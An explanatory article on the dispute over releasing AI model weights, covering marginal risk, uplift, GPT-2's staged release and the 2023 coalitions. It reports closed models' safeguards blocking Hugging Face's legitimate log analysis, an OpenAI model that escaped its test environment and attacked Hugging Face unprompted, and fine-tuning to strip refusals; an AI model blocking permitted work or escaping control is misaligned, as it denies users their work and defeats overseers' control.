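# Values and marginal-risk evidence in the dispute over releasing AI model weights

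## What releasing weights means, and how to tell a factual dispute from a dispute over values

A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, produces text by running its input through billions of numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights little by little until the output is useful. For a leading model, this costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by an international group of experts. The trained weights are stored as files, and anyone with those files and enough computing power can run the model.

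The developer of an AI model has to decide who gets its weights. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify, whether or not the developer also publishes the training data and code. People can use a closed model only through the developer's service, where the developer can monitor use and withdraw access. From 2019, people argued about this choice mostly in terms of freedom, decentralisation and corporate power. From about 2023, they increasingly argued about the narrower question of how much a release adds to the harm people could already do.

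The categories "open" and "closed" simplify a longer scale. Some closed models are used only inside the company, some are available through a chat window, and some accept requests from other companies' software or even allow customers a little extra training. At the other end, a few developers publish everything, but most "open" releases include less. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) point out in *Beyond the Binary* that outsiders cannot rebuild a model from its weights alone, which is why "open-weight" describes these releases better than "open source". The best open-weight models also trail the best closed ones. This capability lag was a few months in October 2026, according to an MIT Technology Review article summarised in Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026).

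### What a downloader can do

Releasing a model's weights gives anyone who downloads them a working copy, whereas a customer of a closed model sends requests to the developer's computers and gets answers back. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) list five consequences: more people get access, they can alter the model more deeply, they can run it on their own machines, and the developer can neither take it back nor see what they do with it.

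Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models for download, encountered the difference in July 2026, after an intruder broke into its systems. Staff wanted a language model to help them analyse a log of more than 17,000 of the intruder's actions. They tried closed models first, but the log was full of real attack commands, so the providers' safeguards (the training and filters meant to make a model refuse or block harmful requests) blocked their requests. Staff then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on their own hardware. It completed the analysis, and none of the attacker's data left the company's systems, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

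The same freedom lets a downloader remove the safeguards. Filters that run alongside the model are trivial to switch off. Removing refusals that the developer trained into the weights takes slightly more work, because the user has to fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a small set of new examples. People have already done this to thousands of open-weight models, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026). Fine-tuning on harmless data can also weaken safeguards by accident, as *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) notes. Some developers therefore try worst-case fine-tuning before release, training their own model on dangerous tasks to estimate what a capable misuser could get from it. Attackers often get past the safeguards of closed models too, but the developer of a closed model can spot the attempt, close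 the account and fix the vulnerability.

Once weights are public, the developer cannot withdraw them. Hosting sites can delete their copies, which deters casual users, but anyone who kept a copy can pass it on. A licence can forbid certain uses but may not prevent them; Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that Meta's models were used for Chinese military purposes despite an explicit prohibition. The developer can publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone install it. Staged release, which means making a model available in steps and observing its use between them, helps only until the weights are released.

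A developer can withdraw a closed model from all its users at once. At 5:21 pm on 12 June 2026 Anthropic, the developer of Claude, received a US government order barring all foreign nationals from its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It disabled both for every customer, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that the order covered even the company's own non-citizen employees. On 30 June Anthropic announced that the government had lifted the controls and that the company would begin restoring access the next day, in a notice Willison (2026) reproduced. Someone who worries about misuse can read this as proof that access to closed models can be cut off when necessary, while someone who worries about power will notice that the government and the company made that decision.

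### The harms each side fears

People who favour restrictions usually start with misuse. Criminals or hostile states might use a capable model to break into computer networks, run scams or develop a biological weapon. In a position statement of July 2026, Anthropic argued that open-weight models may carry a higher risk of misuse because guardrails are hard to apply, use is hard to monitor and nobody can withdraw the weights. It also denied ever having sought a ban. Much depends on whether wider access to a capability helps attackers or defenders more, which is known as the offence-defence balance. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter with more than 200 signatories, argues that defenders against cyberattacks need models as capable as the attackers'. Anthropic's counterexample is biology, where a model might help someone weaponise a virus quickly while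 vaccines and other defences take years.

A different fear is loss of control, in which an AI system acts against the intentions of the people running it and they fail to stop it. Open weights make this problem worse in one clear way, since nobody can shut down every copy of a model that turns out to have a dangerous flaw. But keeping the weights private does not remove the problem. According to the Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026), the intruder at Hugging Face was an OpenAI model that had broken out of its test environment during a cybersecurity exercise, with no human directing the attack.

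Supporters of open weights tend to fear concentration of power, with a few companies or governments deciding what everyone else may do with AI. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute told MIT Technology Review that preventing this is the clearest argument for open models. Kapoor and colleagues point out that the developer of a closed model alone decides which behaviour is acceptable, and every business built on the model inherits that decision. The Microsoft letter adds that customers get locked in to one supplier and that relying on a handful of closed models creates single points of failure. How far open weights would solve these problems is partly a factual question. In a summary of the Kapoor paper, Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models concedes that open weights are unlikely to reduce the power of the few firms that supply chips and computing.

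The cautious side also fears concentrated power, but it worries about different actors holding that power, so two people can use the phrase "concentration of power" to argue for opposite policies. Anthropic's primary concern in its July statement is that an authoritarian government will build the strongest models and use them for permanent military superiority or deep repression. The company considers open weights irrelevant to that danger and would rather restrict chip sales and large-scale distillation (training one model on another's outputs).

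### Marginal risk, baseline, uplift and misuse evidence

Marginal risk is the harm a release adds beyond what people could already do with existing models and other tools. Suppose thieves in a town steal 100 bicycles a year with bolt cutters, and then a hardware shop starts renting out angle grinders, which cut through bicycle locks in seconds. If the rentals raise thefts to 108 a year, their marginal risk is eight bicycles a year, while the absolute risk is 108. Kapoor and colleagues brought this idea into the debate over open models, with a six-step framework for applying it.

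The baseline is the state of the world that the release is compared with. Say a second shop starts renting grinders a year later, and thefts rise from 108 to 110. That is ten more than when thieves used bolt cutters, but only two more than just before the second shop started renting grinders. Both figures are correct. AI developers face the same choice. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* separates a "pre-AI" baseline, such as the technology of 2023, from a "post-AI" baseline that includes the riskiest models already available. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, found that developers also use human performance, their own previous model or a competitor's model. If the baseline moves up with every release, each new model can add very little risk while the total risk keeps rising. For loss of control,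 any baseline is hard to name, because a world without capable AI has no comparable accidents to count.

Uplift is the measured improvement in a person's ability to do a harmful task when using a model, compared with the same task without it. To measure it for the grinder, one could hand locked bicycles to volunteers. If 10 in 100 open the lock within a minute using bolt cutters and 60 in 100 do so with a grinder, the uplift is sixfold. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) proposes this ratio as the standard measure for AI:

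U = performance with AI ÷ performance without AI

The ratio becomes infinite when people cannot do the task at all unaided. It also doesn't show the size of the change, since going from 1 success in 1,000 to 2 gives the same U as going from 30 in 100 to 60. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) warns that the word "uplift" presumes the model helps, which a trial may not confirm. Uplift alone doesn't determine marginal risk, which also depends on how many thieves there are, whether they would bother to use the grinder, and whether cyclists would buy better locks.

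Misuse evidence consists of documented cases in which someone used a model to cause harm, as distinct from laboratory tests of what a model could do. In the town example, it would be a rented grinder that the police find next to a cut lock. Such evidence is hard to collect for AI. Hugging Face had a full log of the intrusion, but when it published its disclosure it still could not say which model had powered the attack or whether that model was open or closed. Developers of open-weight models do not see how people use them, so a lack of known cases is weaker evidence of safety than it would be for a closed model. Özcan and colleagues wrote in 2025 that widespread catastrophic misuse had not yet occurred, and warned against taking comfort from that. Their warning is reasonable, but anyone who gives no weight to years without such cases has to explain what evidence would count.

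### When a position is anchored

Other industries separate measuring a risk from deciding whether to accept it. In US aviation, as Ziosi and colleagues recount, the chance of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. Engineers can estimate whether an aircraft meets that limit, but no experiment could have determined what the limit should be. Disputes over releasing weights mix these two kinds of question, often in one sentence, and the simplest way to separate them is to ask a person what observation would change their verdict on release.

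A position on releasing weights is anchored if no finding about marginal risk would change it. That is not a criticism, since many people would oppose torture whatever a study showed about its usefulness, and few people think less of them for it. But further uplift trials won't change the mind of someone whose position is anchored. Other facts still might, as when someone supports open weights only to spread power and then learns that they don't spread it.

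Two imaginary people, Marta and Idris, agree on every fact. Both believe that releasing a certain model would add 5 in 100,000 to the yearly chance of a deadly attack and would free thousands of firms and hospitals from dependence on three suppliers. Marta opposes the release because the victims would never have agreed to the risk and nobody could reverse the release. Idris supports it because he thinks rule by three companies is worse. No experiment will settle their disagreement, but neither of them is anchored, since Marta would accept an added risk of 1 in 100,000 and Idris would switch sides at 100 in 100,000. A third person, who regards publishing weights as a right like publishing a book and would defend it at any level of risk, is anchored. So is someone who rejects every irreversible release of a powerful model, however well the tests go.

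Suppose Ruth and Chen share the same values, and both would accept a release that adds up to 5 in 100,000 to the yearly chance of a successful attack. They agree that ten groups attempt an attack each year, and that each has a one-in-a-million chance of success without AI. The yearly risk without AI is therefore about 1 in 100,000. A model with uplift U multiplies that risk by U, so releasing it adds (U − 1) in 100,000. Ruth thinks U is 2, so the release would add 1 in 100,000, and she supports it. Chen thinks U is 20, so it would add 19 in 100,000, and he opposes it. The added risk reaches their shared limit at U = 6, so a good trial that put U well above or below 6 should settle their dispute, assuming that success in the trial predicts success in the real world, which is a large assumption.

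Suppose Chen later announces that he supports the release. He may have seen a trial that put U at 3. Or he may have noticed that an existing open-weight model already gives an uplift of 18, so the new one adds only 2 in 100,000 beyond that. In the second case, he has learned nothing new about the model's danger and his values are the same, but he has changed his verdict because his baseline changed. Some critics reject this reasoning. In *marginal risk is bs*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one objects that the whole concept "justifies unacceptable risk-taking". *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) makes a narrower objection, rejecting comparison with existing models specifically for open-weight releases because nobody can withdraw them. The choice of baseline can therefore express a value even when it looks like a technical detail.

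A person's reasons can also change while the verdict stays the same. Chen might accept the trial that put U at 3, drop his worry about that kind of attack, and still oppose the release because of another kind. That could be honest, since people often have several reasons, each sufficient by itself. But if he replaces every reason that evidence removes and never changes his verdict, it is fair to suspect that his position was anchored all along. How people respond when the observation arrives is better evidence than what they said would change their minds. Some stated conditions are also close to worthless. A person who would restrict open weights only after a mass-casualty attack has named an observation, but it would come too late to recall the weights already released.

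## 2015–2022: OpenAI's founding case for openness and the staged release of GPT-2

### Openness as a check on power

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a non-profit research company, with Elon Musk and Sam Altman as co-chairs and $1 billion in pledges. Its founding statement (OpenAI, 2015) called for AI to be "an extension of individual human wills" and to be distributed as broadly and evenly as possible. OpenAI also promised to encourage its researchers to publish their papers and code. The press release reproduced in *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015) ended the sentence about distribution with "as is possible safely", and MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) has the same words. The copy now on OpenAI's website lacks "safely".

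The journalist Steven Levy asked OpenAI's founders whether a "Dr. Evil" could use what they gave away. Altman answered that most people are good, so many AIs in many hands would contain the occasional bad actor, whereas nothing could counteract a single, vastly more powerful AI. His answer rests on a value, that nobody should hold so much power, and on a prediction about the offence-defence balance, which could be wrong even if one accepts the value.

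In *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), published on his blog Slate Star Codex, Scott Alexander argued against OpenAI's case for openness. He imagined a careful developer racing a careless one. If AI can go from weak to superhuman quickly (a "hard takeoff") and is hard to control, then publishing lets the careless developer use everything the careful one has discovered and switch on a superhuman AI without doing the safety work. Alexander conceded that OpenAI's plan made more sense if progress was slow and control was easy.

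In January 2016 someone sent Musk the essay and asked for his counter-arguments. Musk forwarded the message to his colleagues, and Ilya Sutskever, the research director, replied that it would make sense to become "less open" as they got closer to building AI. He wrote that everyone should benefit from AI once it was built, but that OpenAI did not have to share the science. He added that sharing everything was the right strategy for the time being "for recruitment purposes". Musk answered "Yup". The exchange is in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, which also includes Altman's proposal, made before the launch, to require the board's consent for the release of any technology that might endanger humanity. OpenAI (2024) published Sutskever's email to defend itself against a lawsuit by Musk.

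The founders' commitment to publishing was therefore conditional. They expected to publish less as AI became more powerful, but they never defined how powerful it would have to be, and the only sign of this condition in the public statement was the word "safely". Their commitment to spreading the benefits may have been firmer.

### Bostrom's short term and long term

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the dispute its first extended academic treatment. His paper was already part of the argument in August 2016, when Krakovna noted in *Clopen AI* (2016) that people working on AI safety disagreed about openness. The published version, *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), dealt mainly with source code and scientific ideas rather than trained models.

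Bostrom thought openness would probably do some good in the short term by letting more people use existing techniques at almost no cost, although the gain would be small because so much was already public. Over a somewhat longer period, a rule forcing all developers to be open might reduce investment, since companies would find it harder to profit from their ideas. A single lab that chose openness would mostly avoid that problem and would probably speed up progress, which he expected to do more good than harm.

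He asked how openness would affect two long-term problems: getting advanced AI to do what its designers intend, and getting whoever controls it to use it for the common good. Openness makes the first problem harder because it reduces the leading developer's advantage over its rivals. If an AI needs six months of safety work after everything else is finished, a developer well ahead of its rivals can take the time to do it, but one whose rivals have the same code would lose its lead by pausing. With more rivals, it is more likely that at least one will skip the safety work.

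On the second problem, Bostrom agreed with Musk that openness makes it less likely that a small group will monopolise the benefits. But he argued that it also makes global coordination harder, and that if a technology favours attack over defence, as engineered organisms might, each additional independent actor who has it adds to the danger. He also doubted that many AIs would keep one another in check, since AIs built from the same published code might share the same flaw.

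The case for openness depends partly on values. Someone who gives priority to people alive today has a reason to want advanced AI sooner, because almost 1% of the population dies each year, while someone who gives future generations equal weight has more reason to wait until it is safe. Bostrom called his analysis preliminary, and it did not measure the effects of a release.

### OpenAI withholds GPT-2

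On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model trained to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of web text. The largest version, with 1.5 billion parameters, or weights, could continue a prompt for several coherent paragraphs. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) listed four possible misuses: writing misleading news articles, impersonating people online, automating abusive or fake social media posts, and automating spam and phishing. OpenAI released only a much smaller version and withheld the full model, the training code and the dataset.

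Critics complained that OpenAI had asserted the threat without demonstrating it. The digital-rights group EFF pointed out that the company had published a bullet-point list of risks but no rigorous assessment, and had given journalists access that it refused to independent researchers. EFF also rejected OpenAI's phrase "responsible disclosure", a computer security term for keeping a newly found flaw secret until the vendor has fixed it. But nobody could issue a fix for believable fake text, and OpenAI had set no date for a full release.

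Hugh Zhang, an editor at the magazine The Gradient, argued in *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* (2019) that secrecy was the wrong defence against technology like GPT-2. He reasoned that knowing about nuclear weapons protects no one from fallout, but people who know about Photoshop are harder to fool with a doctored photograph, and he expected them to become similarly sceptical of generated text. Zhang still supported restricting sufficiently dangerous physical technologies, and he accepted that a short delay with a fixed end date might be wise even for GPT-2. The magazine also published the opposing argument, *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model*.

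The other main complaint was that withholding the model hurt the wrong people. Anima Anandkumar, then a research director at the chip company Nvidia, told VentureBeat that it would harm students and poorly funded academics while doing little to stop malicious groups from building their own copy. Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2*, estimated that ten rented servers with eight graphics processors each, at about $5,300 a month per server, could train a copy in a month for roughly $50,000, and that trial and error might double the bill. A foreign government planning to interfere in an election could easily pay that, but many of the people who might build defences could not. Howard also thought, however, that OpenAI's decision would give people at least a couple of months to prepare, and he concluded that he did not know whether it should release the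 model.

OpenAI called the staged release of GPT-2 an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right, but argued that AI researchers would eventually need norms for deciding what to publish, as biologists and security researchers already had. CNAS's *Artificial Intelligence Research Needs Responsible Publication Norms* also argued for such norms in October 2019. This argument is stronger than the case for withholding GPT-2 because of its own risks, since practising caution could be worthwhile even on a fairly harmless model. It is also much harder to test, because evidence that GPT-2 was harmless would not count against it. EFF feared that the decision would instead set a precedent that made it acceptable for large private labs to keep their research to themselves.

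### What OpenAI and its partners measured

In May OpenAI released a larger version and said it would continue the release in stages. The schedule below follows *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), the company's final report on the process.

| 2019 | Parameters | Published with the model |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | A technical paper and code for generating text |
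| May | 355 million | Sample texts from all four models |
| August | 774 million | The first version of the report and a template agreement for sharing models |
| November | 1.5 billion | The updated report and a program for detecting GPT-2's text |

OpenAI later referred to its "original staged release plan", but in February it had promised only to discuss the strategy again after six months. MIT Technology Review described the May announcement as a revision. OpenAI said that month that the 355-million-parameter version carried more risk than the smallest one, but that many groups could already train something similar. This reasoning anticipated the later argument about marginal risk.

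Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain at Cornell University tested whether readers believed news articles written by GPT-2. They gave each size of the model the opening paragraphs of a real New York Times article, generated 20 continuations and picked the three or four most readable. Readers found the 355-million-parameter model's articles credible about 66% of the time. The two larger models scored around 75%, statistically similar to real Times articles. In August, in the post announcing the release of the 774-million-parameter version, OpenAI said that such results made it "generally more cautious about releasing language models".

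A follow-up study replaced the hand-picking with an automatic filter, which is closer to how a spammer would work. The three models, from smallest to largest, scored 6.07, 6.72 and 6.91 on a 10-point credibility scale. The last increase was 0.19 points, compared with 0.65 for the one before, and OpenAI said this small gain made it more inclined to release the largest model. But that gain was measured against the version OpenAI had released three months earlier, and the gain over the May release was 0.84. The survey also did not measure uplift, because propagandists can already write or buy believable articles and nobody tested how much time or money GPT-2 would save them.

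Detection was more discouraging. OpenAI's best detector identified text from the largest model with about 95% accuracy, while OpenAI had estimated in August that a usable system would need 99.9% to 99.99%. The difference matters because most text online is legitimate. If a site receives a million human-written posts a day, a detector that wrongly flags 5% of them flags 50,000, while one that wrongly flags 0.01% flags 100. Larger models' text was harder to detect, and someone could evade a detector by fine-tuning the model. In one earlier test, fine-tuning GPT-2 on Amazon reviews cut a simple detector's accuracy to 76%. Solaiman and colleagues were somewhat reassured that platforms also catch abuse through signals such as the timing of posts and the number of accounts sharing an internet address.

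Researchers at the Middlebury Institute fine-tuned GPT-2 on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist texts, and it produced consistent propaganda for each ideology. OpenAI monitored public forums where people had previously organised disinformation or hate campaigns. It saw some discussion of misusing GPT-2, mostly among people with little technical understanding, and this had declined by mid-May. By November it had found nobody writing code for spam or phishing with the model. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged that this monitoring could not rule out work by governments or sophisticated criminals.

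OpenAI chose its own research partners, so their independence was open to doubt. The Stanford report *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) later proposed that a neutral board decide who gets early access, so that auditors need not fear losing access over unflattering findings.

### The full release, and what it showed about predicting harm

OpenAI released the 1.5-billion-parameter version of GPT-2 in November 2019. It cited minimal evidence of misuse and the useful applications people had built with the smaller versions, and said the full model would help detection research. Withholding the model had also become much less useful, because more than five groups had told OpenAI by August that they had replicated GPT-2, and other developers had since released larger language models. Two students at Brown University published a similar model, partly to prove that they could.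 Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, had also trained one and planned to publish it, but other people talked him out of it. In *Addendum: Evaluation of My Model*, he thanked them and reported that his copy performed significantly worse than the original.

No known wave of GPT-2 disinformation followed. In 2026, Nathan Lambert wrote in Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* that many people had expected disinformation to make text models too dangerous to release somewhere between GPT-2 and GPT-4, but that it "had different bottlenecks". The laboratory tests correctly showed that GPT-2 could produce believable articles and extremist propaganda, but they were a poor guide to harm, probably because a shortage of text was not what limited propagandists.

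OpenAI may still have been right to wait. Nobody can observe what would have happened after a full release in February, and a precaution against an uncertain danger can be sensible even if the danger never arrives. GPT-2's record also provides little evidence about a model that could help with something harder to obtain than prose. The experiment's clearest weakness was that OpenAI never specified what result would stop it. In August it said that a partner's finding or malicious use might change its plans, but it didn't say what credibility score or how many incidents would be too high.

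### Paid access to GPT-3, and the open releases of 2021–2022

In 2020 OpenAI built GPT-3, more than a hundred times larger than GPT-2, and sold access to it instead of releasing the weights. The company said that the income would fund its research, that few outsiders could run such a large model anyway, and that it could cut off people who misused it. OpenAI later said it had realised in 2017 that it would need billions of dollars a year, far more than it could raise as a non-profit. Withholding GPT-2 had brought in no revenue, though some critics suspected a publicity stunt. With GPT-3, OpenAI had both safety and commercial reasons to withhold the weights, so it is hard to tell from the decision alone which mattered more.

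Open research had long been the default in computer science (XLab, 2024), and other groups soon built open alternatives. EleutherAI, a volunteer collective that Leahy co-founded, released models from 2021, partly so that safety researchers could study them. In 2022 Meta shared the OPT family of models but gave the largest only to approved researchers. That same year, the international BigScience project published BLOOM, which was about as large as GPT-3.

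In 2022 Stability AI, a British start-up, briefly staged the release of Stable Diffusion, which generates images from written descriptions. It offered the model on its own servers first and planned to publish the weights later, but someone leaked them 12 days after the hosted release, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023). With image models, a feared misuse did occur. Lambert, who thinks the alarm over text models was premature, says that open image models are well past the point of enabling sexual or other deepfakes of people without their consent.

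Stability's success also gave OpenAI a new reason to consider openness. On 1 October 2022, Altman emailed the board to propose that OpenAI release a model about as capable as GPT-3 that people could run on their own computers, before Stability or someone else did. He argued that this would discourage others from releasing similarly powerful models and make it harder for new competitors to raise money (evidence in Musk's lawsuit, quoted in Willison 2026). OpenAI did not publish another open-weight language model until gpt-oss in August 2025.

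## 2023–2024: The coalitions for and against open models, and the values they appealed to

### From the LLaMA leak to Llama 2

In February 2023 Meta announced a family of language models called LLaMA. Researchers could apply for the weights, which Meta granted case by case and only for non-commercial research. About a week later, on 3 March, someone uploaded the files to the message board 4chan, according to Computing's *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online*, and after that anyone could copy them. Meta sent takedown requests, but Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* reported that the company still believed its way of sharing models balanced "responsibility and openness".

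On 18 July Meta dropped the restriction and published its next model, Llama 2, which anyone could download and almost anyone could use commercially. In its announcement Meta (2023) argued that this was safer because outside developers could test the model and help fix its flaws. It also said that everyone would benefit, "not just a handful of big companies", in a statement quoted in Axios' *Meta releases latest AI model for commercial use* (2023). Meta had business reasons too, since a company whose model others build on can use their improvements in its own products and hire engineers who already know its tools.

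*Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) estimates that training the largest Llama 2 model, which took about 1.72 million processor-hours, would cost between $1.7 million and $3.4 million at $1–2 an hour, excluding salaries, data and failed experiments. Renting enough hardware to run the finished model cost about $4 an hour. By releasing it, Meta gave universities and small companies, as well as criminals, a model they could hardly have made themselves.

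### The defenders and their reasons

Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, opened its *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness* for signature on 31 October 2023, the day before governments met in Britain for a summit on AI safety. More than 1,800 people signed it, including Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist; Arthur Mensch of the French start-up Mistral; Anjney Midha of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z); a lawyer from EFF; Amba Kak of AI Now, an institute critical of large technology companies; and France's digital minister. They called openness "an antidote, not a poison" for AI safety. They also admitted that they disagreed on the main question in dispute, how open-source AI "should be managed and released".

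Many supporters of open models distrusted large companies. Ben Brooks, who used to run public policy at Stability AI, makes the case in the podcast interview *Ben Brooks on the Rise of Open Source AI* (Frazier, Brooks and Patja, 2025). He says that if AI is going to transform the economy, a world in which three or four Californian companies charge everyone else for access to it is "very scary". Nobody elected the people who run those companies, and they answer mainly to shareholders.

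This argument depends on a value and on the factual claim that publishing weights takes power away from these companies. Seger's team thought it did so only partly. Open models put pressure on rivals' profits, but few organisations can afford to train a leading model, and those that can are able to adopt whatever the open-source community invents. The team quoted David Widder and his co-authors, who wrote that even the most open AI does not give people the resources to build a model from scratch. One co-author, Sarah Myers West, ran AI Now with Kak. So AI Now and Meta could sign the same statement, but evidence that Llama mainly strengthened Meta would have given AI Now a reason to leave the coalition and Meta a reason to stay.

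For venture investors, the main value was competition. A start-up that can download a capable model doesn't need the money to train one or a larger rival's permission to use one. Investors also argued that safety rules would favour big companies, since Google can easily afford legal fees that could bankrupt a firm of ten people. The venture firm a16z had money at stake, and in December 2023 it led a large investment in Mistral. But Lina Khan, who then chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, had no such stake, and in July 2024 she too argued that open-weight models could free start-ups from dependence on closed developers. She and the investors would probably have disagreed if one of those start-ups had become a monopoly, because its investors would have profited.

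The Open Source Initiative (OSI), which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, took the appeal to liberty furthest. Its post *Meta's LLaMa license is not Open Source* argued that people should be able to decide how to use their technology without asking anyone. On this view, a licence should not exclude any person or purpose, and even a clause telling users to obey the law is a problem, because the law may be unjust. But Meta's licence required companies with more than 700 million monthly users to get separate permission, barred everyone from using Llama 2's output to train other language models, and banned a list of uses in an attached policy. EleutherAI accused Meta of spreading "misinformation" by calling the model open source, in a post quoted in The Decoder's *Meta's LLaMA 2 is not open source, says open source watchdog*. Three months later, the heads of OSI and EleutherAI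 signed the joint statement alongside LeCun.

The Open Source Initiative (OSI) gave one factual reason for refusing to restrict uses: nobody can tell in advance which ones will turn out well. The people who wrote the core of the Linux operating system did not know that it would end up in medical devices and rockets. But someone who regards free use as a right doesn't need that reason, and holds an anchored position. It was less clear whether OSI's own position was anchored. In early 2024 it endorsed the paper by Kapoor and colleagues, saying in *New risk assessment framework offers clarity for open AI models* that there was too little evidence to characterise the marginal risk of open models. If later evidence had shown that the risk was high, OSI could no longer have used that defence and would have had to choose between its two reasons.

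Civil-liberties groups cared more about limits on the state. In the 1990s, EFF fought American export controls on encryption software by arguing that code is a form of speech, though Brooks notes that the courts left many questions from that period unresolved. If weights are also a kind of publication, a government should have to show a serious danger before suppressing them. Mozilla (2024) made a cautious version of this argument in a letter with the Center for Democracy and Technology, urging the White House and Congress to "exercise great caution" before regulating the publication of open models. This position puts the burden of proof on those who want restrictions, without ruling out that they could meet it.

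Academics had a further reason to support openness, since scientists normally publish their results for others to check. Their factual claim, that outside scrutiny makes technology safer, rested mainly on decades of experience with software. In December 2023, IBM and Meta launched the AI Alliance around this idea. It had more than 50 founding members and collaborators, including NASA, the physics laboratory CERN and the Cleveland Clinic, and it planned to develop safety tests and tools as well as open models. The chip companies AMD and Intel, both far behind Nvidia in AI hardware, also joined. One of the alliance's aims was a livelier market for that hardware.

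Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said the AI Alliance's work would help "whether models are shared openly or not", so a hospital or a space agency could join without supporting the release of any particular model. Maginative's *IBM and Meta Form The AI Alliance* pointed out that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were missing from the list of members. Microsoft, which published the industry's letter in defence of open weights in July 2026, was also missing.

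### Europe's exemption for open-source models

In Europe the argument was also about national autonomy. A country whose hospitals and courts run on American models depends on American companies and, through them, on the American government. If the weights are stored on local computers, the American government can't switch the models off. This worry was fairly abstract in 2023, but less so after June 2026, when a US order led Anthropic to cut off its newest models for every customer.

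Mistral, the best hope for a European alternative, published the weights of its first model in September 2023. One of its advisers, Cédric O, was a former French digital minister. That November, as negotiators were finishing the EU's AI Act, France, Germany and Italy proposed replacing its binding rules for general-purpose models with codes of conduct. Open-source groups had asked for a narrower change in July, when Hugging Face, EleutherAI, Creative Commons and others argued that people who publish a model for free should not face the same paperwork as a company that sells one.

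The final EU AI Act kept the binding rules but exempted some open models from part of them. The developer of a general-purpose model with a free and open-source licence does not have to prepare the technical documentation that other developers owe to regulators and business customers, but must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The exemption does not apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training takes more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, whose weights it published in July 2024, took about 3.8 × 10²⁵. Lawmakers used the amount of computation as a rough substitute for danger and did not consider the marginal risk of a given release.

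Less than three months after negotiators agreed on the Act, Mistral launched its most capable model, Mistral Large, as a closed model and announced a partnership with Microsoft. This was a rare test of the different reasons people on the same side had for supporting the company. An official who wanted a European champion could still count a closed French model as a success, although the American partner was awkward, but for someone who had defended Mistral because it was open, the launch was a defeat.

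### The case for holding weights back

Before LLaMA, members of Congress had already called Stable Diffusion a threat to national security when Stability AI first released it, and had asked the national security advisor to stop its distribution with export controls, according to Brooks. Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, who led a Senate subcommittee on technology, objected to LLaMA in a letter to Mark Zuckerberg dated 6 June (U.S. Senate, 2023). They conceded that openness helped research and could stop "a few select corporations" from dominating AI. But they complained that Meta had apparently released LLaMA without any meaningful assessment of the risks, when it should have known that the weights would spread. They wanted companies to be accountable for foreseeable harm, and they thought that, for the moment, developers could control abuse of closed models more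 effectively.

In their June 2023 letter to Meta, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley gave weak evidence of LLaMA's risks. They wrote that ChatGPT refused to write a note posing as someone's son and asking for money, while LLaMA wrote it. Almost anyone can write such a note unaided, so the example shows that LLaMA lacked safeguards but not that it helped fraudsters much. Their better example was Stable Diffusion, which people had already used to make pornographic fakes of real women. Open-source advocates treated the letter as a threat, according to VentureBeat, although most of it was questions that Meta could have answered by publishing a careful risk assessment.

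Protesters gathered outside Meta's San Francisco office on 29 September 2023. Their organiser, Holly Elmore, argued in a press release, which insideHPC published as *Protestors to Meta AI* (2023), that nobody can recall weights after a release, even if the model turns out to be unsafe. She appealed to precaution, and wanted governments to regulate AI as they regulate medicines or aeroplanes, so that a model has to be safe before anyone releases it. But the protest's slogan was that sharing weights is "fundamentally unsafe". Taken literally, this means that no model could pass a safety assessment, unlike a new drug, so an assessment might not have satisfied the protesters.

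According to Elmore, LeCun had said he was not worried about bad actors getting powerful AI, and Meta was trusting that good people's AIs would defeat bad people's AIs. In 2015, Altman had given much the same answer to the question about "Dr. Evil". This answer is a prediction about the offence-defence balance, and people who share all of LeCun's values could reject it.

The protesters' supporters disagreed about whether existing models were dangerous. One reader of *Protest against Meta’s irreversible proliferation (Sept 29, San Francisco)*, Elmore's announcement on a forum for effective altruists, objected that current models were not nearly dangerous enough to worry most AI safety researchers. The same reader expected the Llama models released so far to do more good than harm, and advised her to protest against Meta's policy for future models instead. Another reader thought the existing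 models were harmless but planned to attend because later ones might help terrorists. Elmore replied that the existing models were unsafe too. She had also accused Meta of not being truly open source. A reader called this accusation the exact opposite of her other complaint, and she later removed it.

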